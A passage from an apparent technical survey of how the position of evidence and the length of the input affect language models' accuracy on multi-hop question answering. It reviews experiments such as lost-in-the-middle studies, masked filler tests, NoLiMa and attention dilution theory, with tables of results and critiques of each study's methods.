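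Among small models, the effect of evidence position on accuracy depends on the architecture and even on the prompt. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared three models of about 2.8 billion parameters, using ten documents and 800 questions. A standard transformer, which uses full attention, was 5.2 points more accurate with the evidence at the start than in the middle. Two state-space models, which keep a running state as linear attention does, had no such advantage. All three did better with the evidence at the end. Repeating the question before and after the documents, however, gave one state-space model a 10-point advantage at the start. A different prompt template reduced the transformer's advantage at the start from 7 points to 0.5, so results from a single template can mislead.

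### Moving several facts apart

In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) extended the test to multi-hop questions. They used HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with two to four gold documents among 20. There are 190 possible pairs of positions for two gold documents and 4,845 possible sets for four, so the team tested only eight or nine arrangements for each number of hops. The gold documents were next to each other in some arrangements and separated by distractors in others.

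The table gives accuracy in percent on two-hop questions for GPT-3.5-Turbo and for MPT-7B, a small open model.

| Places of the two gold documents | GPT-3.5-Turbo on MuSiQue | MPT-7B on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 56.2 | 51.9 |
| 5 and 6 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| 10 and 11 | 41.2 | 46.5 |
| 15 and 16 | 43.9 | 49.5 |
| 19 and 20 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| 1 and 5 | 53.8 | 41.6 |
| 5 and 10 | 40.9 | 38.5 |
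| 10 and 15 | 38.2 | 41.5 |
| 15 and 20 | 45.2 | 47.2 |

Scores for the adjacent pairs follow the familiar U-shaped curve. Comparing a separated pair with the two adjacent pairs at the same positions shows whether distance itself lowers scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 38.2 with the documents at positions 10 and 15, below its scores at both 10–11 and 15–16. The drop was only a few points, however, and disappeared when one document was near either end. MPT-7B was more sensitive to separation. All four of its separated placements scored below both matching adjacent placements, by up to 6.6 points relative to the lower of the two.

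The effect did not appear on four-hop questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where GPT-3.5-Turbo scored between 88.7 and 91.3 percent in every arrangement. Many of those questions ask which of two named things has some property, so a model can often guess correctly. The scoring also accepted any reply that contained the right name.

Asking for a chain of thought raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on two-hop MuSiQue questions in every arrangement, but narrowed the gap between the best and worst arrangements only from 18 points to 14. On four-hop questions, it lowered accuracy in eight of nine arrangements.

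### What changes as the window fills up

These experiments used inputs of a few thousand tokens. Studies with inputs around 100,000 tokens had often failed to find the U-shape, which made the original result look unreliable. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They measured input length as a share of each model's context window, from 6 to 100 percent. The six open models they tested had windows of 8K to 128K tokens and 24 to 70 billion parameters.

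The U-shape appeared when the input filled no more than about half the window. In fuller windows, accuracy for evidence at the start fell to or below the level for the middle, while accuracy at the end held steady, so the models did best with evidence near the end. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128K tokens, had found a similar pattern. On its long inputs, models generally did best with text near the end, and often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start.

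The half-window figure is a rough average. Veseli and colleagues suspect that it reflects how often short and long texts appear in the models' training data. If so, it may not hold for models trained differently. They tested no window above 128K tokens, so it is unclear whether a million-token model's positional bias would also change at 500,000 tokens.

They also asked whether the position of the evidence affects reasoning directly or only by affecting how well the model finds the evidence. Each of their 400 items had two yes-or-no questions. In one item, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires both statements.

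Depending on the model, accuracy on the reasoning question was 72 to 82 percent when the model got the retrieval question right and 35 to 52 percent when it got it wrong. The position of the evidence also mattered much less after successful retrieval, and for some models, including Mistral-Small-24B, accuracy was almost the same at every position. After failed retrieval, accuracy dropped sharply when the evidence was in the middle of the context. Veseli and colleagues conclude that the position bias in reasoning comes largely from retrieval.

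The evidence for this is good but indirect, because a confusing item could cause both errors at once and a model can get a yes-or-no retrieval question right by guessing. The experiment shows that models fail to find evidence in bad positions. But since the two premises sat together in one short passage, it doesn't test the case where one is easy to find and the other is not.

### Is a chain as weak as its weakest link?

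Zhang and colleagues designed their study of recognition and synthesis failures around that case. They gave models 18 documents, two of them gold, and divided the positions into early, middle and late groups of six. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,246 questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a dataset built on fictional news. Exact-match grading keeps the MuSiQue scores low.

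In the first layout, both gold documents were in the same group, one in the first slot and the other one to five places away. On MuSiQue, changing the distance between them changed accuracy by 1.87 points on average, while moving both to another group changed it by 8.31. Ministral-8B lost 14.75 points when both moved from the early group to the late one. Zhang and colleagues infer that models treat the context in coarse zones and that the distance between the documents hardly matters.

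This conclusion may go too far, because five places is a short distance. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested longer distances in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, also on two-hop MuSiQue questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.2 percent with the gold documents at positions 5 and 6 (counting from zero) and 32.9 percent at 12 and 13, but only 26.8 percent at 5 and 13. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions lost 4 to 5 points in the same comparison. Reversing the two documents, so that the second hop came first, made no consistent difference, which is somewhat surprising because a token cannot attend to later text.

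The boundaries between zones are also less sharp than the averages imply. On one part of 2WikiMultiHopQA, Ministral-8B scored 31.7 percent with the gold documents in the first two places and 20.7 percent when the second was moved to sixth place. The same move within the middle group made almost no difference. The first few places probably have an advantage that averaging over six places hides.

In the second layout, Zhang and colleagues put the two gold documents in different groups. They found that accuracy fell towards its level when both documents were in the weaker group, and called this the weakest link effect. In their main example, Ministral-8B scored 29.71 percent on MuSiQue with both documents early, 18.67 percent with both in the middle, and 21.54 percent with one in each position.

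The average of the first two scores is 24.19, but a simple average is the wrong comparison. A question with two hops fails if either hop fails, so one should multiply. Suppose the model notices an early document with probability *e* and a middle one with probability *m*, independently of each other, and then joins the two correctly with probability *c*. The expected accuracies are

both early: c·e²

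both in the middle: c·m²

one in each: c·e·m = √(c·e² · c·m²)

For Ministral-8B this gives √(0.2971 × 0.1867), or about 23.6 percent. A strict weakest-link model would give the lower of the two scores, 18.67 percent. The measured score, 21.54 percent, is slightly closer to the value expected if the hops were independent.

The next table makes the same comparison for other models. The result for the 32-billion-parameter model comes from a follow-up test with 600 questions.

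| Model and groups | Both in the better group | Both in the worse group (strict minimum) | One in each, predicted for independent hops | One in each, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, early and middle | 29.7 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, early and middle | 35.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, early and late | 35.7 | 27.6 | 31.4 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, early and middle | 38.2 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 30.5 |

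The measured scores are all below the prediction for independent hops, and the last is below even the strict minimum. With 600 questions, that last score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so its difference from the minimum may be chance. The shortfall from the independent-hop prediction is larger for longer chains. On four-hop MuSiQue questions, Qwen3-8B scored 39.3 percent with all the gold documents early and 28.6 percent with all of them late. Moving one of the four to the late group lowered the score from 39.3 to 30.1 percent, while independent hops would give about 36.3 percent. All 20 combinations of model and placement with three or four hops scored below the prediction for independent hops.

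Splitting the evidence lowers accuracy more than independent hops would suggest, but a weakest-link effect need not be the cause. Splitting also moves the documents further apart, which hurt accuracy in the experiments by Baker and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. In addition, when both gold documents were in the same group, one always took the group's first slot, which for the early group is the very start of the input, whereas their slots varied when they were in different groups. This raises the "both early" score and therefore the prediction. Questions of unequal difficulty would lower the measured score further. Even so, one badly placed document can cancel much of the benefit of placing the others well.

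### Telling the model where to look

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate failures to recognize evidence from failures to combine it. They added an instruction that named the two gold documents by number and told the model to rely on them, which should help if the model had overlooked a document. On MuSiQue, the instruction raised accuracy for late evidence by 4.83 to 11.49 points, depending on the model. It helped less for early evidence, by 1.73 to 7.26 points, so the gap between positions narrowed.

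In the follow-up test, such an instruction strongly affected Qwen2.5-32B's score. With one gold document early in the context and one in the middle, the model scored 30.5 percent without the instruction and 46.7 percent when the instruction gave both documents' numbers. It still scored 35.8 percent when only one of the two numbers was right, but 14.0 percent when both were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognition is the main bottleneck. They also point out that the instruction not only restores a missed document but also cuts the search from 18 documents to two, which probably makes the joining step easier. They therefore treat the gain as an upper bound on recognition failure. That holds only if the model follows the instruction fully, which the scores make uncertain. Ministral-8B scored 37.4 percent on MuSiQue with the gold documents alone, but only about 23 percent with late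 evidence and the instruction. The distractors were still causing errors, either because the model kept reading them or because they disrupted the joining step.

The effects were weaker on NeoQA, where position mattered little and the instruction raised accuracy for late evidence by no more than 4.2 points. One possible reason is that many NeoQA questions need two facts that a model can look up separately, such as two dates, whereas MuSiQue questions depend on a bridge entity. Another is that NeoQA is multiple-choice, and the options may give the model words to search for. The distractors also matter. The original ones came from the same fictional story as the gold articles. When the team replaced them with articles from other stories, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.8 points higher with early evidence than with late evidence.

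Thinking before answering removed much of the problem. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B did about as well with 16 distractors as with the gold documents alone, and it was hard to mislead with wrong document numbers. Thinking increased its output on NeoQA from roughly 250 tokens per question to 1,500. On MuSiQue, however, distractors still reduced the thinking model's accuracy somewhat. Naming the gold documents there raised its score by 2.6 to 5.3 points, so it was probably still missing some of them.

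None of these multi-hop experiments included a model close to the strongest of 2026. The effect is probably much smaller in those models, since they show little position bias with single facts and usually generate reasoning before answering. This is a guess until someone repeats the split-layout experiments with them.

### Attempts to correct the bias

One way to reduce position bias is to shorten the documents. Baker and colleagues replaced each one with a summary of at most 50 tokens, and separately with a list of extracted facts. Both methods flattened the curve, but mostly by lowering its ends. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's best score with summaries was 41.1 percent, only slightly above its worst score of 38.2 percent with full documents. A summary written without a particular question in mind can easily drop the detail that links one document to the next.

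Another approach, a 2023 method called attention sorting, moves the important documents to a better position in the input. It measures how much attention each document receives as the model begins its answer, moves those with the most attention to the end, and repeats the process, typically five times. Because repetition is slow, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested sorting only once in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*. They assumed that most documents are irrelevant, used the attention those documents receive to estimate the model's bias at each position, and corrected for this bias before sorting.

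They tried the shortcut on inputs of about 28,000 tokens with a single gold document.

| Method | Llama-2-7B extended to 32K | Llama-2-7B extended to 64K with YaRN |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.83 | 35.83 |
| One sort | 94.83 | 47.17 |
| One sort with bias correction | 94.83 | 55.83 |
| Five sorts | 95.50 | 70.67 |

The correction did not help the first model, which a single sort had already nearly fixed. For the second, which strongly favors the end of the input, it closed only 37 percent of the gap between one sort and five. Tang and colleagues chose the settings using the same questions on which they reported results. That should have made their method look better, so the negative result is fairly convincing for these two models. An automated research system ran the study and wrote most of the paper, with human review. The models are old and small, and the test questions require only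 one hop. Multi-hop questions should be harder for any method that sorts by early attention, because early attention may miss Passage B, as DeepSeek's indexer may.

A third approach, described in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), increases the model's attention to chosen parts of the prompt. Applying the method to the middle passages could flatten the U-shape in Qwen3 models with little loss at the ends, but applying it to all passages slightly worsened the bias. A user would therefore need to know in advance which positions the model underuses.

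Training can make position matter less without such knowledge. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on synthetic questions about short segments placed anywhere in contexts of 4K to 32K tokens. Some questions required two or more segments. The resulting model, FILM-7B, lost much less information from the middle of the context.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on its own best answers. For multi-hop questions, they put both gold documents at the end of the input, where the model reasons best, and recorded its chain of thought. They then moved the documents elsewhere and trained the model to write the same reasoning. They used only 500 MuSiQue questions, each with four different document placements.

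The method cut the gap between Qwen2.5-7B's best and worst placements from 11.6 points to 4.8. Accuracy rose in every placement, from 38.4 to 51.3 percent in the best and from 26.8 to 48.1 in the worst. The gain in the best placement shows that the training taught the model more than how to ignore position. Another method, which trained on written reasoning without varying the positions in this way, raised accuracy in the best placement nearly as much, to 51.0 percent, but left a gap of 9.3 points. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the new method cut the gap from 9.0 points to 4.9.

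## Experiments that lengthen the input and keep the question fixed

Another kind of experiment adds irrelevant text to the input and leaves the question and the gold evidence unchanged. For the Velmouth question, an experimenter would keep Passages A and B and surround them with ten, a hundred or a thousand unrelated pages. If accuracy falls, the added text caused the drop, because the question is no harder.

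Comparisons that don't keep the question fixed are hard to interpret. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, report that Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score drops from about 0.56 to 0.30 when inputs grow from 40 to 50 percent of its context window. They used each document at its natural length, so their longer inputs were different documents with different questions. Some of the drop could come from harder questions.

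Even with a fixed question, filler makes the input longer and can distract the model if it resembles the evidence. Length alone might matter because attention has more tokens to cover or because the evidence ends up further from the question. A user can reduce distraction by choosing the input more carefully, but if length itself does harm, even text that doesn't distract the model can make its answers worse.

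### HotpotQA and SQuAD at up to 2,048 tokens

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, compared multi-hop questions from HotpotQA with questions from SQuAD, where each answer lies in a single passage. They gave two OpenAI models 200 questions from each dataset and graded the answers by exact match.

| Model and question set | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
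|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 |

GPT-4.1 lost 27 points on HotpotQA and only 6.5 on SQuAD. Dhara and Sheth conclude that multi-hop reasoning is much more vulnerable to irrelevant text, but the way they built the inputs allows another explanation.

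They cut a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer and put pieces of other questions' contexts in front of it. The window usually contains everything a SQuAD question needs. A HotpotQA question needs two of ten shuffled paragraphs, and 256 tokens hold only two or three, so the window can easily leave out one of the two. In the Velmouth case, it would include Passage B, which gives the town, but perhaps not Passage A, which names the architect.

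A model with only Passage B can still answer "Harnwick" if it is the only childhood town in the input. Adding fourteen pieces of filler may introduce other childhood towns, and the model cannot identify the right one without Passage A. The drop on HotpotQA may therefore come largely from such guesses failing more often. Some of the remaining correct answers could also come from memory, since even GPT-4o-mini scores nearly 30 on HotpotQA without any passages.

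### Recall and fact chaining up to 128,000 tokens

MLRBench, which Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, keeps every fact needed to answer the question, however long the input. It uses bAbI, a set of simple stories in which people move between rooms and pass objects to each other. Hengle and colleagues scattered the sentences of each story, in order, among distractor passages that language models had written in a similar style. They also translated the stories and questions from English into six languages.

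A recall question, such as where a person is, can be answered from one sentence. To answer a fact-chaining question, such as where the football was before it was in the garden, the model has to track who carried the football and where they went. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in percent, when it is prompted to reason step by step.

| Language | Recall, 16K tokens | Recall, 128K | Fact chaining, 16K | Fact chaining, 128K |
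|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76 | 42 | 30 | 8 |
| Spanish | 69 | 32 | 12 | 9 |
| Chinese | 51 | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| Arabic | 58 | 14 | 31 | 5 |
| Hindi | 56 | 25 | 9 | 1 |

In English, accuracy fell by 34 points on recall and 22 points on fact chaining. Fact chaining started lower, so it had fewer points to lose, but it lost a larger share of its accuracy, 73 percent compared with 45 percent for recall. Its final accuracy of 8 percent is worse than random guessing, since the stories use only about half a dozen rooms.

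Fact chaining could decline faster because each chain gives the model several chances to miss a fact. If a chain depended on two independent recalls, its accuracy would fall with the square of recall accuracy. Starting from 30 percent at 16K, this predicts 23, 15 and 9 percent at 32K, 64K and 128K, close to the measured 21, 14 and 8 percent. On these figures, worse recall is enough to explain the decline, without any separate weakness in joining facts.

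The explanation does not fit every prompt. When the prompt contained solved examples instead of a request for reasoning, English recall fell only from 69 to 62 percent between 16K and 128K tokens, while fact chaining fell from 21 to 8 percent. Squaring the ratio of the two recall scores would predict a fall to only about 17 percent. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separated context length from proof depth by asking for proofs of different depths from the same context. Longer contexts and deeper proofs lowered accuracy by comparable amounts.

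Averaged over all languages and tasks, using a chain of thought instead of answering directly raised Llama's score from 51.3 to 59.8 percent when there were no distractors, but lowered it from 31.7 to 25.3 percent at 128K tokens. With a chain of thought, the score fell 12 points when the first distractors lengthened the input to 2K tokens, and only 3 more points between 2K and 16K.

These results come mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024. Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same downward trend in a smaller test.

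### Evidence that shares no words with the question

In many needle tests the question repeats words from the evidence, so a model can find the right sentence by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this overlap. One needle places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version replaces Dresden with Saxony, the state that contains it, which adds another step.

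These questions combine a fact from the text with facts from the model's parametric knowledge, whereas the text contains both facts needed for the Velmouth question. They still test a central difficulty of multi-hop questions, recognising that a passage such as Passage B is relevant when the question does not name the link.

GPT-4o scored 99.3 percent on short inputs and 69.7 percent at 32K tokens. Of the 13 models tested, 11 fell below half their short-input scores at 32K. Accuracy fell more on two-step questions than on one-step ones. When the question repeated the needle's wording, accuracy hardly fell, which suggests that the models could still access the sentence but had trouble recognising it. Reasoning models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, also lost more than half their accuracy at 32K on a set of the hardest questions.

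Modarressi and colleagues also varied the needle's position within only the last 2,000 tokens, so that its distance from the question did not grow with the input. Accuracy on the two-step questions still fell as they added text before the needle, so distance from the evidence cannot be the whole cause of the decline.

Small models still struggle with this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's score on NoLiMa fell from 30.6 percent at 4K tokens to 4.0 percent at 32K, while its score on a single-fact task from RULER fell only from 85.2 to 75.4. The paper's method, which adjusts the position encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa scores from 36.7 to 56.5 percent at 4K and from 17.2 to 29.1 at 32K, though scores still fell steeply with length. A later version of the test, in *The Bottleneck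 Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), also requires models to cite the needle.

### Separating length from distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to measure the effect of length when a model can find everything it needs. They split short problems into evidence and a question and put filler between the two. The evidence formed one block at the start of the input, where models usually find it most easily.

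The experiments used four tasks: the MMLU exam, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, short programming problems from HumanEval, and variable summation. In variable summation, the model is given the values of 50 variables and has to add three of them. This is the closest of the four to a multi-hop question because the model has to combine separate facts, although they are all in one list.

To test retrieval, Du and colleagues asked the models to copy out the evidence and question word for word in a separate run, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU items exactly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy on the questions fell from 63.2 to 39.0 percent. On variable summation, Mistral-7B copied 99 percent of the items exactly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 68 to 2 percent.

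Retrieval was imperfect in other cases. For instance, Mistral's copying score on MMLU fell by 29 points at the same length. The copying test also shows only that a model can reproduce the evidence when told to. In the main MMLU test, the model had to name an option immediately, without first restating the problem, so it may have failed to use evidence that it could have copied.

Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting by replacing the essays with whitespace, and then by masking it. Masking blocks all attention to the filler but leaves the position numbers unchanged. In another version, they put the whitespace first and the evidence directly before the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

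| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler | Whitespace before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable summation | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

The accuracy in the first column comes from the essay runs. It varied by up to about two points between experiments.

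Masking is the most informative condition because the model attends to exactly the same tokens as in the short problem, with no attention weight on the filler. Only the distance between the evidence and the question changes, by 30,000 positions, so that distance must cause the performance loss.

Distance cannot explain the loss in the last column, however, because the evidence there is as close to the question as in the short problem, so that loss must come from the whitespace itself. On variable summation, moving the evidence next to the question cut the loss from 48 points to 20, so distance and whitespace both seem to matter. On MMLU, moving it made almost no difference.

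The closed models lost much less when whitespace separated the evidence from the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored 100 percent on variable summation at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini gained 6.2 on GSM8K and lost 3.9 on MMLU. Claude's results are harder to trust. Its MMLU score dropped from 82.2 to 14.6 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it probably failed to answer in the required format. Its figures for variable summation and HumanEval are also identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

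### Is masked filler a fair test of length?

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, replicated the masking result on MMLU with newer small models but questioned its meaning. Adding 30,000 masked tokens lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B by 11 to 18 points. Liu then compared masked and visible filler in a simpler task, where a sentence gives the secret code of a river and the model has to complete the same sentence at the end.

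At 32K tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96 to 99 percent of the time with neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48 and 54 percent. Length doesn't explain the drop, since the input was just as long when the filler was visible. But masking leaves a long gap between the visible tokens' positions, which a model never encounters in training.

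Whitespace may be unnatural as well. On MMLU with 4,096 tokens of filler, the same model scored as follows:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Neutral text | 57.5 |
| Masked | 53.9 |
| Whitespace | 36.0 |

Here whitespace did far more harm than text, although Du and colleagues had chosen it as the weaker distraction. In the models they tested, whitespace did reduce performance less than essays on most tasks, so the effect varies between models. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so it is still unknown how much such text would reduce performance at 30,000 tokens in a task that requires reasoning.

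Liu attributes retrieval failures to competition for attention instead. Filler made up of similar sentences about secret codes reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to between 11 and 21 percent at 8K to 32K tokens. But many of these sentences gave different codes for the same river, with no indication of which was right, so even a model that understood the whole input could only have guessed. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without such contradictions, accuracy stayed between 97 and 100 percent, even though the filler had the same format as the evidence. The experiment is good evidence that neutral text does little harm to simple retrieval, but weaker evidence that distractors greatly reduce accuracy when the right answer is still identifiable.

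*UNREAL* (2026) offers a less ambiguous comparison on NoLiMa. Each input contained the needle passage plus either random passages or passages that a search step had picked as relevant. The number of passages was the same in both cases, so length cannot account for the difference in accuracy. The search results lowered accuracy more, and the difference grew as passages were added. MLRBench found a smaller effect at 12K tokens, where accuracy was 70 percent with distractors written to resemble the stories and 74 percent with random characters.

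Filler therefore clearly distracts models when it resembles the evidence or seems relevant to the question. The case for an effect of length alone is strongest for small open models on tasks that involve more than retrieval, and it rests largely on experiments with two artificial kinds of filler.

### Reciting the evidence before answering

If long inputs harm reasoning even after successful retrieval, a model should reason better over a short input. Du and colleagues tested this with a two-step method in which the model first copies out the relevant parts of the input, then answers from a new prompt that contains only the question and the copied text.

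On GSM8K problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, close to the model's 70.6 percent without filler. A test with GPT-4o on RULER is more relevant to multi-hop questions because RULER's QA2 task uses HotpotQA questions and requires the model to pick out the gold documents itself.

| Method | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
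| Direct answer | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 63.2 |
| Recite, then answer | 73.2 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 65.4 |

Recitation improved GPT-4o's accuracy at every length, with the largest gain, 4.0 points, at 32K. But it did not make the model more robust to length, as accuracy fell by 7.8 points between 4K and 128K with recitation and by 8.0 points with direct answers. The model no longer sees the long input in the second step, so the remaining decline probably comes from copying the wrong documents or leaving one out in the first step.

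Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on good retrieval. They left the open models out of the RULER results because poor retrieval made those models score lower with the method than when they answered directly.

### Reasoning models in 2026

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024. The closest test on newer reasoning models is *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), which put about 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems. Each problem was complete and came at the end of the input, so the models did not have to find or combine information from the plays.

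| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after the plays | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after the plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

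All five models scored lower and wrote less reasoning, though Gemini's drop of 2.5 points is small enough to be chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini's score did not drop, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent. These differences suggest that sensitivity to irrelevant text depends heavily on the model. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026.

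The plays did not seem to confuse the models. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, the model wrote briefly that the text was irrelevant and moved on. It cut back mainly on checking its answer, writing 12 percent less reasoning than usual before its first candidate answer and 36 percent less after it.

To find out whether the filler caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost complete, removed the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B write them again. With no filler in the input, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21 percent of the time. With 16,000 tokens of filler and identical preceding reasoning, it did so 46 percent of the time and wrote "wait" and "alternatively" less than half as often. Even 128 tokens of filler raised the share that ended to 26 percent.

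## Theories of why position and length affect answers

The simplest explanation for why added text lowers accuracy is attention dilution, in which tokens compete for a fixed total of attention. But dilution works the same way wherever the evidence is, so it can't explain the U-shaped curve. It also doesn't explain why unmodified models break down almost as soon as an input exceeds their training length. Researchers have separate theories for these effects, and for how many hops a model can complete before it has to write out intermediate steps.

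### Attention dilution

Suppose one gold token scores *g* points higher than each of *n* distractor tokens, which all score *s*. Softmax then gives the gold token the weight

w = e^(s+g) / (e^(s+g) + n · e^s) = e^g / (e^g + n)

With *g* = 10, e^g is about 22,000. The gold token gets 0.85 of the attention among 4,000 distractors but only 0.02 among 1,000,000. Solving for the gap that gives a chosen weight yields

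g = ln n + ln(w / (1 − w))

To keep a weight of 0.85 among a million distractors, the gap would have to grow from 10 to about 15.5. Each doubling of the input adds only 0.69 to the required gap, but the model has to produce that increase from the same evidence and question.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a version for distractors with unequal scores. If *m* distractors score within Δ points of the gold token, the gold token's attention weight is at most 1/(1 + m · e^(−Δ)). For example, one hundred distractors within 2 points limit the gold token to at most 7 percent of the attention, even if there is little other text. A distractor 2 points behind the gold token takes as much attention as about 3,000 tokens that are 10 points behind. This fits the experiments in which passages resembling the evidence did more harm than neutral filler.

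Bansal and colleagues also hid one faulty line in up to 10,000 lines of code, and one faulty entry in logs of up to 500 bank transactions. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters fell sharply as the surrounding text grew. Their remedy is to have the model process the input once, then train it for a few steps on short pieces of that input, changing only the matrices that produce queries. This widens the gap for that input. The method raised Qwen3-4B's average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-document benchmarks, though training on the input could also help in other ways.

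The derivation describes one head in one layer, but a real model has many heads and dozens of layers, and a single head with a wide enough gap may be enough. Later layers can also amplify a weak signal, especially if the distractors' value vectors point in different directions and largely cancel out. Training on long texts can widen the gap, and YaRN's temperature widens it directly. Dilution also can't explain the masked-filler experiments, where accuracy fell even though the filler received no attention.

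### A U-shape before any training

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* derives the U-shape from two features of the network, causal masking and residual connections. Causal masking lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. A residual connection adds a layer's output to the vector the token already had, which preserves the old content.

Before training, queries and keys are random and unrelated, so on average a token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. The table shows the consequence in a small example with four tokens and two layers, giving the percentage of the last token's final vector that comes from each input token. The bottom row assumes that each layer keeps half of the old vector.

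| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two layers | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26 | 19 | 16 | 39 |

After one layer, the last token's vector is an equal mix of all four tokens. In the second layer, it becomes the average of the four vectors from the first. Token 1 contributes to all of those vectors and token 4 to only one, so the first token gains influence. Residual connections restore the influence of the last token, and the middle tokens benefit least from either effect.

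For a long input and *H* layers without residual connections, the influence of the text at relative position *x*, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With two layers, the influence is 4.6 one percent of the way in and 0.69 at the midpoint. Adding more layers concentrates it further at the start.

The derivation leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer and defines influence by gradients, meaning how much a small change to an input token would change the final vector. For an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, the measured curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted one. Removing RoPE left the curve's shape almost unchanged, so the bias does not require position encoding.

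The evidence that the bias outlasts training is weaker. In the pretrained version of the same model, the most influential positions had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential, up from about 100 times before training. But the inputs were documents cut to 2,048 tokens, with no question that required information from the middle, and relying on the most recent words helps a model predict the next word of an article.

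The paper's conclusion calls the bias "a structural inevitability", although its introduction says it is not insurmountable. Near-perfect retrieval in the strongest models of 2026 supports the milder claim. These models generally still use causal masking and residual connections, so those features can't permanently limit what a trained model retrieves.

### A U-shape from training demands

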